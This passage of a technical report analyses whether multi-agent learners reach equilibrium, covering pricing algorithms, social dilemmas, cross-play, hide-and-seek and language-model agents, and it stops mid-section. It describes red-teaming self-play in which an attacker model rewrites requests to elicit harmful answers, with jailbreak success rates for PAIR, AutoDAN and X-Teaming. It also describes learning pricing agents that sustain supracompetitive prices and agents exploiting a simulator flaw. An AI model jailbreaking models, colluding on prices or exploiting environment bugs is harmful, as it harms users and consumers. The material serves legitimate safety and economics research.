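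A large loss in reward when agents swap partners across training runs is a sign of overfitting to a partner, but it doesn't measure distance from equilibrium. In a game where two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, one run may settle on the first action and another on the second. Both pairs are at a Nash equilibrium with zero exploitability, yet they earn nothing when they swap partners, a loss of 100%. The loss can also be small when every policy is highly exploitable, because the agents from other runs weren't trained to exploit it.

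Training an adversary is less informative when agents can gain by working together, since the adversary can ruin the result by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore restricts the search to rational adversaries, whose behaviour would make sense with some possible partner. One policy scored 240 with its training partner but only 4.6 with such an adversary. The policy relied on both agents moving clockwise around each other, a convention the adversary did not follow.

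### Games with hidden information

The best evidence that neural policies can approach equilibrium comes from two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Good play in these games usually requires randomising, so plain self-play is especially likely to cycle. DeepNash (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) learned Stratego, a board game in which players can't see what each other's pieces are. It combined two methods described earlier, neural replicator dynamics and a pull towards a reference policy that changes during training. It won 84% of its ranked games against expert human players on an online platform, which placed it third in the platform's all-time ranking.

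DeepNash shows that training designed to converge can produce strong play in a game far too large to solve. Its win rate, like KataGo's, doesn't measure how close it came to equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues list no exact exploitability figures for the method from the original work.

Their own study provides such figures for seven algorithms. For years, many researchers had believed that ordinary policy gradients fail in these games and that agents need algorithms from game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the failures came from poor settings. They compared three policy-gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent and the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with four others: DeepNash's method, PSRO, a neural form of fictitious play, and a method based on regret minimisation.

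The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. For every combination of game and algorithm, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 sets of hyperparameters with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for 7,000 runs in total. All the networks had the same architecture and trained for 10 million steps.

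The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other methods beat them. DeepNash's method and neural fictitious play matched or approached them in some cases but usually did worse. PSRO mostly did badly. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the sum used in this report, so its maximum in these games is 1. In each of the four board games, the median exploitability of PSRO's policies was about 0.99 or higher during tuning, so at least half the runs produced policies that were almost as exploitable as possible.

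Neural policies trained with magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in one version of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Hex. At 0.20, a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time would win 60% of games if there were no draws. Methods that store the policy in a table instead of a network reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games. The neural policies were hundreds of times more exploitable than these best available solutions, but far less exploitable than policies that have failed completely.

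Exploitability depended heavily on the settings. It was lowest on average when the entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their policies random, had a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set this coefficient between 0 and 0.01 by default. The benefit of a larger bonus fits the earlier results on exploration, though the bias from a constant bonus may explain part of the remaining exploitability. In a related result, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the best policy one policy-gradient method has reached so far, though not necessarily its latest, converges to an equilibrium of the regularized game.

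Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the result and tuned the competing algorithms themselves, so they published every run and their code. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each older approach, and that all the algorithms seemed to keep improving after 10 million steps. Even so, the study seriously weakens the claim that ordinary self-play must end far from equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, a developer who uses enough regularisation and tunes it carefully can get fairly close to equilibrium.

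### A thousand agents

Results for two opposed players say little about large groups with mixed interests. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, trained up to 1,000 agents on networks taken from social media and from a hunter-gatherer community. The agents try to guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Some receive a noisy private clue, and all of them see their neighbours' previous guesses. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can guess or abstain. Its reward is

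α × (accuracy) + (1 − α) × (agreement with neighbours)

A correct guess scores 0.1 for accuracy and a wrong one −0.2, and the score for agreement works the same way.

To test for a Nash equilibrium, Seier and colleagues froze the trained population and trained a new policy from scratch for one randomly chosen agent. They did this separately for three agents. The average reward of the retrained agents rose by up to 20%, with the largest gains when α was high and reward depended mainly on accuracy. The population had therefore not reached an equilibrium, although Seier and colleagues describe its policies as stable. That stability is weak evidence that learning had converged, because they lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of training, which would have stopped the policies from changing anyway.

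Some of the gain may also have come from giving the retrained agent its own network. The original agents all shared one small network, with an identification number to distinguish them. The retrained agent may have learned something that the shared network lacked the capacity to represent, in which case longer joint training would not have closed the gap.

Only three of the 1,000 agents were tested, so the population's total exploitability is unknown. The total would also be hard to compare with two-player games, because it sums the gains of all 1,000 agents. The gain per agent is easier to interpret, but it only measures how much one agent could gain while the other 999 stayed the same. If many agents retrained at once, each would face a different population, and the test doesn't show whether they would still gain or how the group's opinions would change.

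## Which outcome learners reach when several are possible

Many games have more than one equilibrium, so someone who is sure that agents will reach one may still not know which. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. For learning agents, the outcome depends on the learning rule, the starting policies and the exploration schedule, and an analyst can't infer any of these from the game's payoffs.

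### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

The Stag Hunt from the section on exploration has two pure equilibria, one in which both hunters choose stag and get 3 each, and one in which both choose hare and get 1.5 each. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than 60% of the time.

An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If the hunters are gradient learners who take small steps, they end up hunting stag when their initial probabilities of doing so add up to more than 1.2, and hare when they add up to less. If both probabilities start at random, the pair ends up hunting stag only 32% of the time, although both hunters would prefer that outcome.

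Changing the learning rule moves the boundary between starting points that lead to stag and those that lead to hare. Under the replicator equation it is curved, and about 35.5% of starting points lead to stag. Suppose one hunter starts with a 95% probability of hunting stag and the other with 20%. Gradient learners end up hunting hare, because the first hunter shifts away from stag before the second has learned to hunt it. With replicator learners, a probability close to 100% changes slowly, so the second hunter has time to learn that stag yields a higher reward, and both end up hunting it.

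Hare has the larger basin because it is risk-dominant. In any game with two players, two actions and two pure equilibria, including asymmetric games, we can find the risk-dominant equilibrium by taking each player's loss from being the only one to switch away and multiplying the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who switches to hare while the other stays with stag drops from 3 to 2, so the product for stag is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who switches to stag while the other stays with hare loses the whole payoff of 1.5, so the product for hare is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If a lone hare hunter got 1 instead of 2, the product for stag would rise to 4, and gradient learners would reach stag from 63% of starting points.

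Persistent noise strengthens this effect. The hunters leave the stag equilibrium only if random mistakes push their probability of choosing stag from 100% to below 60%, and they leave the hare equilibrium only if mistakes push it from zero to above 60%. The first shift is more likely, so the hunters spend most of their time at hare in the long run. Garrido-Merchán lists this as one way learning departs from what a central planner would choose, because noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium even if another gives everyone a higher reward.

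### Pricing algorithms

Pricing is the best-studied case of equilibrium selection among learning agents. Firms increasingly let software set prices, and competition authorities worry that the programs could learn to keep prices high without the firms agreeing to do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two simulated firms that sell similar products, which cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, both firms choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and the cheaper product attracts more customers.

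If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. When the firms meet repeatedly, remember past prices, and care enough about future profits, many prices in between can also be equilibria, because each firm can threaten to answer a price cut with cuts of its own.

Each firm in the experiment uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. It observes the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, and keeps an estimate for each of 15 prices in every state. The agents choose at random at first and explore less and less as training continues. Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

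(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per round at the equilibrium price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. If both charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322, a profit gain of 0.87.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination. In the setting they studied most closely, the average gain was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. The agents did not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude.

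The researchers considered a pair of agents to have converged once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. At the midpoint of their settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) likewise considers Q-learning too slow to learn live in real markets. However, profits in the simulations rose well before convergence, and firms could train their agents in simulation before using them.

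### What happens after a price cut

Economists count high prices as collusion only if each firm keeps its price high because it would lose from cutting it, so high prices alone don't show that the agents collude. If both firms charge 1.775, one can raise its profit for a single round from 0.322 to about 0.353 by cutting its price to 1.60. To test whether such a cut would raise profit in the long run, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent in trained pairs to cut its price for one round.

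The other agent responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next round. Both agents then raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total discounted profit of the agent that made it, typically by 3 to 4%.

Two further results fit the idea that the agents had learned to punish. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which makes future punishment matter less, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the agents couldn't remember past prices and so couldn't respond to a price cut.

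### High prices from poor learning

Other researchers obtained high prices from agents that could not have been using punishment. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares two ways of learning. Asynchronous learners update only the estimate for the price they charged, as in ordinary Q-learning. Synchronous learners also work out what every other price would have earned. In a simple market, asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices. The same researchers' *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* reports this contrast for agents that give no weight to future profits, so the threat of punishment cannot influence them.

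Abada and Lambin (2023) found apparently collusive behaviour among agents that buy and sell stored electricity. They argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause, because an agent that rarely tries competitive behaviour may never learn that it is profitable.

Exploration also explains much of the difference between these results and the original experiment. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) simulated two firms with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and no memory of past prices. The only equilibrium was to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents that began with random exploration almost always reached it, but agents with optimistic initialisation, which Asker and colleagues had used, did not. These agents start by greatly overestimating what every price will earn, and they switch to another price each time one earns less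 than estimated. They stopped at prices well above cost without discovering that they could gain by undercutting each other.

### Learners that fall into step

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how agents without memory can keep returning to cooperation. In its game, two players each have $2 and choose whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of, say, 1.8 and the players split it equally. Both get $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

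Suppose both players use Q-learning, currently prefer to cooperate, and act at random in 10% of rounds. Each defects in only 5% of rounds, so its estimate of the value of defecting changes slowly. Because the partner usually cooperates, that estimate eventually rises above the one for cooperating, and the player switches. The partner now does badly by cooperating and switches too. Once both defect, each updates its estimate for defecting in 95% of rounds, so it falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes and still mostly reflects the rounds when both cooperated. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both players return to it.

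Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The players explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each player's payoff depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that players who start with identical estimates prefer cooperation about 99% of the time in this example. The cycle disappears if the players explore enough, or if they update the estimates for both actions equally fast, which explains why Asker and colleagues' synchronous learners behaved competitively.

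Spontaneous coupling does not necessarily explain the original pricing experiment, where the agents remembered past prices and explored extensively. But it shows that high prices among agents that don't communicate are not enough evidence of punishment. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov also report that some more sophisticated algorithms can exploit agents that only seem to collude, so better algorithms could make such high prices less common.

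### Testing the agents without their partners

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and examined their policies after learning had stopped. The high prices appeared again. Applying the profit-gain formula to prices instead of profits gave an average of 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775 and a profit gain of about 87%. The agents also reacted to a forced price cut as before, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

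Further tests make it harder to see that reaction as deliberate punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced an agent to raise its price instead, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then recovered as before. Calvano and colleagues had discussed this behaviour in 2023, noting that some standard punishment strategies also respond to price rises, though they found it puzzling that agents would learn to do so.

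The return to high prices is also weak evidence of punishment. In 89% of the pairs, all 225 states led to the same attractor, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs with random Q-values returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. These results don't rule out punishment, because a strategy that punishes briefly and then forgives would also lead back to high prices from every state.

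The more direct test is whether an agent could gain by switching to its best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each agent's exact best response to its partner's fixed policy and found that switching to it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair was at an equilibrium. The agents had not found these deviations because they had almost stopped exploring. Most pairs had reached a fixed point of learning that was not a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

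This appears to contradict the original study, which reported that about half the runs reached a Nash equilibrium and that agents lost only 0.2% on average by not playing optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure measures what an agent would gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned policy. A full best response can gain more because it also changes the agent's choices in states that the pair rarely visited during training. The original study's description is consistent with this reading, because it obtained the values by solving linear equations, which works only if the agent's later choices are fixed.

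Differences in training account for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for 2 million rounds instead of waiting for its policies to stabilise. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best response gained 10.4%, which is still far from zero, though the sample is small.

Both groups found that the agents' coordination depends on their partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different runs without further learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues let rematched agents keep learning, the agents' profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Replacing a competitor's software would therefore disrupt the high prices, but possibly not for long if the newly paired agents keep learning.

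The number of available prices also matters. With 100 prices instead of 15, the index in the 2026 study fell to 0.24, equivalent to a profit gain of about 37%. Calvano and colleagues still found a gain of 70% with 100 prices. Training time may explain the difference between the two studies. With 100 prices, each agent has a million Q-values to learn, so in 2 million rounds it updates each value only twice on average.

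### Petrol stations and simpler software

Field evidence suggests that pricing software can raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. They found that margins in markets with two competing firms rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This pattern suggests that the software affected competition, since software that only helped a station understand its customers should also have raised margins for a lone adopter.

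We can't tell from the pattern how the programs kept prices high. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers typically can't identify the mechanism from studies of this kind. The results from petrol stations are compatible with learned punishment, with learners that become synchronized, and with shared software. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites work by Cao and Hu showing that a shared AI model can raise prices by making sellers' prices move together.

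Firms may end up charging high prices without using reinforcement learning. In one common approach, a firm tries random prices, estimates how demand depends on its own price, and then charges the best price according to that estimate. The estimate is wrong if it leaves out the competitor's price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that such methods can systematically lead to prices above the competitive level without punishment or threats. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss these cases.

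### Social dilemmas with many moves

Cooperation between pricing agents comes at their customers' expense, but in other settings people would want agents to cooperate. Cooperation is a single choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in most tasks it is a policy made up of many actions. In 2017, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for stochastic games in which policies, rather than single moves, have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

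In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, but removing the other agent leaves more apples for the one that fired. The agents were independent deep Q-networks. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

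In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both receive a reward if they are near the prey when one of them catches it. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger or when a wolf could share it from further away.

Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attributed this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone. In both games, greater capacity favoured the more complex policy, so an analyst could not have predicted the effect from the finished policies' payoffs alone.

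### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An agent can also influence the outcome by taking the other agent's learning into account. In 2017, Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary gradient learner treats the other agent's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent expects the other to take a gradient step of size η and adds a correction to its own gradient:

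η × (effect of the other's policy on my payoff) × (effect of my policy on the other's gradient)

In Matching Pennies, where a and b are again the departures from a fair coin, Row's ordinary gradient is 4b. Column's policy affects Row's payoff at the rate 4a, and Row's policy changes Column's gradient at the rate −4. Row therefore follows 4b − 16ηa. The −16ηa term pulls Row back towards a fair coin, and a similar term pulls Column back, so the players spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it.

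In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues let each agent condition its choice on the previous round. Mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 per round, and mutual defection gave each −2. Pairs of ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98, so they almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If Row copies Column, the gradient pushes Column towards cooperation, which benefits Row. LOLA's correction includes that benefit in Row's update.

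Memory is essential here. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the more likely a player's partner is to cooperate, the more the player gains by defecting. Row's cooperation would therefore push Column towards defection, so the correction pushes Row further towards defection.

LOLA can also make both agents worse off, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that will adapt to it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with two players who choose numbers x and y to minimize losses of (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, respectively. Ordinary gradient learners stop when x + y = 1, where the losses add up to zero. With η = 0.1, two LOLA agents raise x + y to 1.25 because each expects the other to lower its number in response, and their losses add up to 0.625. Letcher and colleagues proposed a modified rule that reduces the correction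 when it would disturb an equilibrium in this way.

### Conventions and cross-play

In cooperative games, researchers call the partner-swapping test from the previous section "cross-play". It shows whether agents with identical interests have learned conventions that only their training partners share.

Hanabi, a common test, is a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. A hint can carry extra information if the players share a convention. For example, a hint about a card's colour might mean that the partner should play its newest card.

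In 2020, Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained several pairs of agents with the same algorithm. The agents scored about 24 with their training partners but only about 2.5 with agents from other runs, because each pair had developed a different code for hints. The high scores with training partners didn't reveal this mismatch.

A simpler game from the same study shows how training can avoid some of these failures. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, a pair usually settles on one of the nine. Players from different runs match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is a better choice with a partner from another run because it is the only one that stands out.

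Hu and colleagues got agents to find such solutions with other-play, a method that randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game during training. In Hanabi, they shuffled the colours so that no convention could depend on the difference between red and blue. This raised the cross-play score to about 15, or about 22 for agents that also practised predicting their own cards. Other-play requires the designer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and it can't help agents choose between conventions that differ in more than their labels. A high score between runs of one algorithm also doesn't guarantee that its agents will work well with people or with other algorithms.

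### Hide-and-seek

In the cases so far, the possible outcomes were known before training. In a competition with many possible actions, agents can also find strategies that the designers never considered. Each new strategy gives the opponents a new problem, and their solution creates another. Researchers call such a sequence of self-generated challenges an autocurriculum.

The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues described in 2019. Teams of hiders and seekers moved around a simulated area with walls, where they could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At the start of each game, the seekers had to wait while the hiders prepared. The hiders earned 1 point in each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the play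 area, so agents were not directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to lock the ramps out of reach. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

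A simplified version of the game shows what an equilibrium analysis could have predicted. The entries give the hiders' payoff.

| | Seekers chase | Seekers use ramps | Seekers ride boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiders run** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Hiders build a shelter** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Hiders also lock the ramps** | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Hiders lock everything** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only locking everything guarantees the hiders a payoff of 1, so the analysis predicts the last stage. It doesn't show that the agents would pass through the earlier stages or how long they would stay in them. The hiders' defence against ramps worked for roughly 270 million games. A developer who stopped training during that period would have seen stable behaviour and had no reason to expect seekers to ride on moving boxes.

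The analysis also works only if the table includes the last column, riding boxes. Without it, locking the ramps would be enough, as the researchers expected. A complete analysis would have had to start from everything the simulator allowed, including features its designers had not noticed, and the full game is far too large to solve that way. Training agents against each other revealed the missing column, but another 500 million games might reveal another.

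## Whether the results carry over to language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far were tables of numbers or small neural networks that each learned one game. A language model is a much larger network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program acts on that text, for instance by sending messages, running code or setting prices.

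Groups of language-model agents can change in three ways. Developers can train several agents together, so each update to one agent's weights changes the task for the others. Agents with frozen weights can adapt to one another within a conversation or through stored notes. A company can also replace one version of a model with the next. Different parts of the earlier mathematics apply to each of these ways.

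| What changes | Mathematics that still applies | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in joint training | Gradient dynamics, rotation, exploitability | Each agent has its own parameters and adjusts its action probabilities directly |
| Text the agents can see | Attractors, basins, sensitivity to the start | Agents follow a known rule that responds to payoffs |
| Model version | Replicator dynamics for shares of a market, cross-play | Strategies come from a fixed list and change in small steps |

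### Attackers and defenders that share weights

Safety training offers a clear case of joint learning. In red-teaming, an attacker writes prompts meant to make a model produce harmful text. Usually the attacker searches for weaknesses in a frozen model, and developers then retrain the model to resist those attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained both sides at once. One model played both roles under different instructions. The attacker rewrote a harmful or harmless request, the defender answered, and a separate judge model labelled the result. The defender earned reward for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker received the opposite reward, apart from small extra rewards for following the format and keeping the request's original intent.

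Sharing weights changes the dynamics of a zero-sum game. Suppose a single parameter c sets how far both players lean towards heads in Matching Pennies. Row's gradient is 4c and Column's is −4c, so they cancel and c never changes, even if it starts at a pure strategy, where exploitability is 2. A language model can behave differently in each role, so the two roles share weights only partly. If each player's lean is the sum of a shared parameter and one of its own, gradient learners with very small steps move around the equilibrium again, this time on ellipses.

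The way an algorithm rescales rewards can also cancel the learning signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, loses the strategic part of its gradient in zero-sum self-play if it normalises both roles' rewards together. Such a run could look stable because the agents had stopped learning about the game. Liu and colleagues normalised each role's rewards separately and found this critical for training one model in both roles.

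### A guarantee that holds only at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model. In the idealised game, an unsafe answer gives the defender −1, a safe answer gives it at least 0, and refusing is always safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would have to be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing every prompt, so this would not be an equilibrium.

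The reward used in training also penalises refusing harmless requests. If harm and refusal have equal weight, a harmful answer to a request that the judge labels harmless scores zero, which is no worse than refusing it. The proof then no longer reaches a contradiction. An ideal defender could still score higher by giving a helpful and harmless answer, but the option of refusing everything is no longer enough to prove safety.

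In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the method, Jaques (2025) makes the guarantee conditional on the game converging to a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't promise convergence. Their evidence that training came close to equilibrium is that the defender's harmlessness rate against its training attacker stabilised near 100%. Like KataGo's high win rate, this is weak evidence of how well the defender would do against new opponents. Training stopped after 200 steps, when the learning-rate schedule had cut the step size to about a third of its initial value.

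A better test is to freeze the defender and search for a best response to it. Liu and colleagues tried three automated attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. PAIR repeatedly refines a prompt, AutoDAN optimises one, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after self-play training.

| Model size | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
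|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion parameters | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

The training game had only one request and one answer. X-Teaming goes beyond that game, so its success doesn't rule out that training reached an equilibrium. PAIR and AutoDAN are closer to the game the defender trained on. Different judges scored the attacks, which could explain some of the successes, but a defender covered by the theorem should have given no unsafe answers. There is no good evidence that training reached the equilibrium, and these results suggest it didn't.

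Training still made the models safer. On a set of ready-made adversarial prompts, the largest model's rate of harmful answers fell from 74% to 37%. Training only the defender on fixed attacks reduced it to 51%. At the end of the talk, Jaques calls the procedure 95% safer than standard training, but that figure comes from the most favourable benchmarks. Across nine measures of how well models refuse harmful requests, the four models that had already received safety training each improved by an average of between 33% and 45%.

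### Oscillation and collapse

OpenAI has used the same idea on a larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker together with several defenders. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever a defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. This pattern would be a cycle only if the attacker also returned to strategies it had abandoned.

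Wallace and colleagues tested whether attackers forgot old skills by pairing attackers saved at different stages of training with saved defenders. A player circling in Matching Pennies would alternately win and lose against any one saved opponent as training went on. Later attackers were instead almost uniformly better against every defender, which is evidence of progress rather than circling. This is OpenAI's own account, and the comparison used a single type of task and doesn't measure how exploitable the final defender is.

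In some earlier runs, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often ended up repeating a narrow class of attacks. Adding varied defenders reduced this problem, much as a league of opponents did for AlphaStar.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports that earlier methods for training language models through interaction often become unstable or collapse. Its own method, which trains three roles together, kept improving for over 250 steps. R-Zero, an earlier method, had reported improvement over only 45 steps for the model that solves problems and 15 for the model that sets them.

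Such collapses need not come from interaction between learners. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a collapse in single models learning to use tools. Fragments of the special tokens that mark a tool call spread into ordinary text until the calls no longer worked, although the models' underlying ability was largely intact. In *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026), training became unstable after a moderate number of steps whether the model worked with one controller or several. In *Co-RL* (2026), training remained stable when a group of models learned from one another, but not under several methods in which a model rewards itself.

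To attribute a collapse to joint learning, researchers would need a control run that trains the same model for the same time against a frozen partner. If the control run also collapses, rotation between the learners can't be the cause. If only the joint run collapses, researchers could check a record of both policies to see whether they rotated before the collapse.

Joint training should settle more easily in games with strict pure equilibria, which attract many learning rules. The results in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) are consistent with this. Language models rarely played the equilibria of small games before fine-tuning, but played the pure ones much more often afterwards. In games that required coordination, they tended to settle on one equilibrium.

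### Frozen models that adapt through text

If developers freeze the weights, the state of the system is the text the agents can see, such as the conversation so far and any notes they keep. Each agent's output becomes part of another's input, so the next text depends only on the current text and chance. This is still a dynamical system, and it can have several attractors.

The theorems about circling and regret don't carry over to language-model agents, because they assume a particular learning rule. A frozen model may respond to a loss by changing its action, repeating it or copying its partner. Raising a language model's temperature doesn't guarantee convergence, because the setting uses the same formula as Boltzmann exploration but applies it to scores for possible next tokens, not to estimated payoffs.

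Interaction alone can change what a frozen model does. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two copies of GPT-2, a small model released in 2019. At a very low temperature, one category of output appeared in about 4% of rounds when the copies ran alone. When one copy received the other's messages but couldn't influence it, the receiver's rate rose to about 25% while the sender's stayed at about 4%. Recorded messages from a third copy had a similar effect, so the change didn't depend on mutual adaptation, but testing each agent alone would still have missed it.

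*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how groups of language-model agents form conventions. In most of the experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained points if they chose the same name and lost points otherwise. Each agent had a record of only its own last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a population. Nearly all the agents used the same name within a few dozen meetings each.

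Some names became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. In the matching game described earlier, a slight bias was enough to determine which convention won. A slight asymmetry in how agents react to a failed match could have the same effect on the group, and testing an agent alone would not reveal it. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. Enough of these agents could overturn the convention, and the share required ranged from a few percent of the population to more than half, depending on the model.

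### Prices, incentives and promises

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in a market like the one used to test Q-learning. The agents saw past prices and profits and wrote notes to themselves. Within 300 rounds they were charging more than the competitive price, whereas Q-learners had needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to converge.

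The prices depended on how the researchers worded the instructions. In both versions, they told the agents to seek the highest long-run profit, but in one they added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Agents given that reminder charged less, though still more than the competitive price. A small change in wording can therefore influence which outcome frozen models reach, much as the exploration schedule does for Q-learners.

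Incentives can also switch a group abruptly from one outcome to another. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) placed 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents on a line of positions numbered 0 to 15. The reward for a position rose to a peak of 12g at position 12, while position 0 gave a control bonus of γ. Agents also received a small reward for sharing a position with neighbours. A smooth model predicted that the group would shift gradually as g and γ changed.

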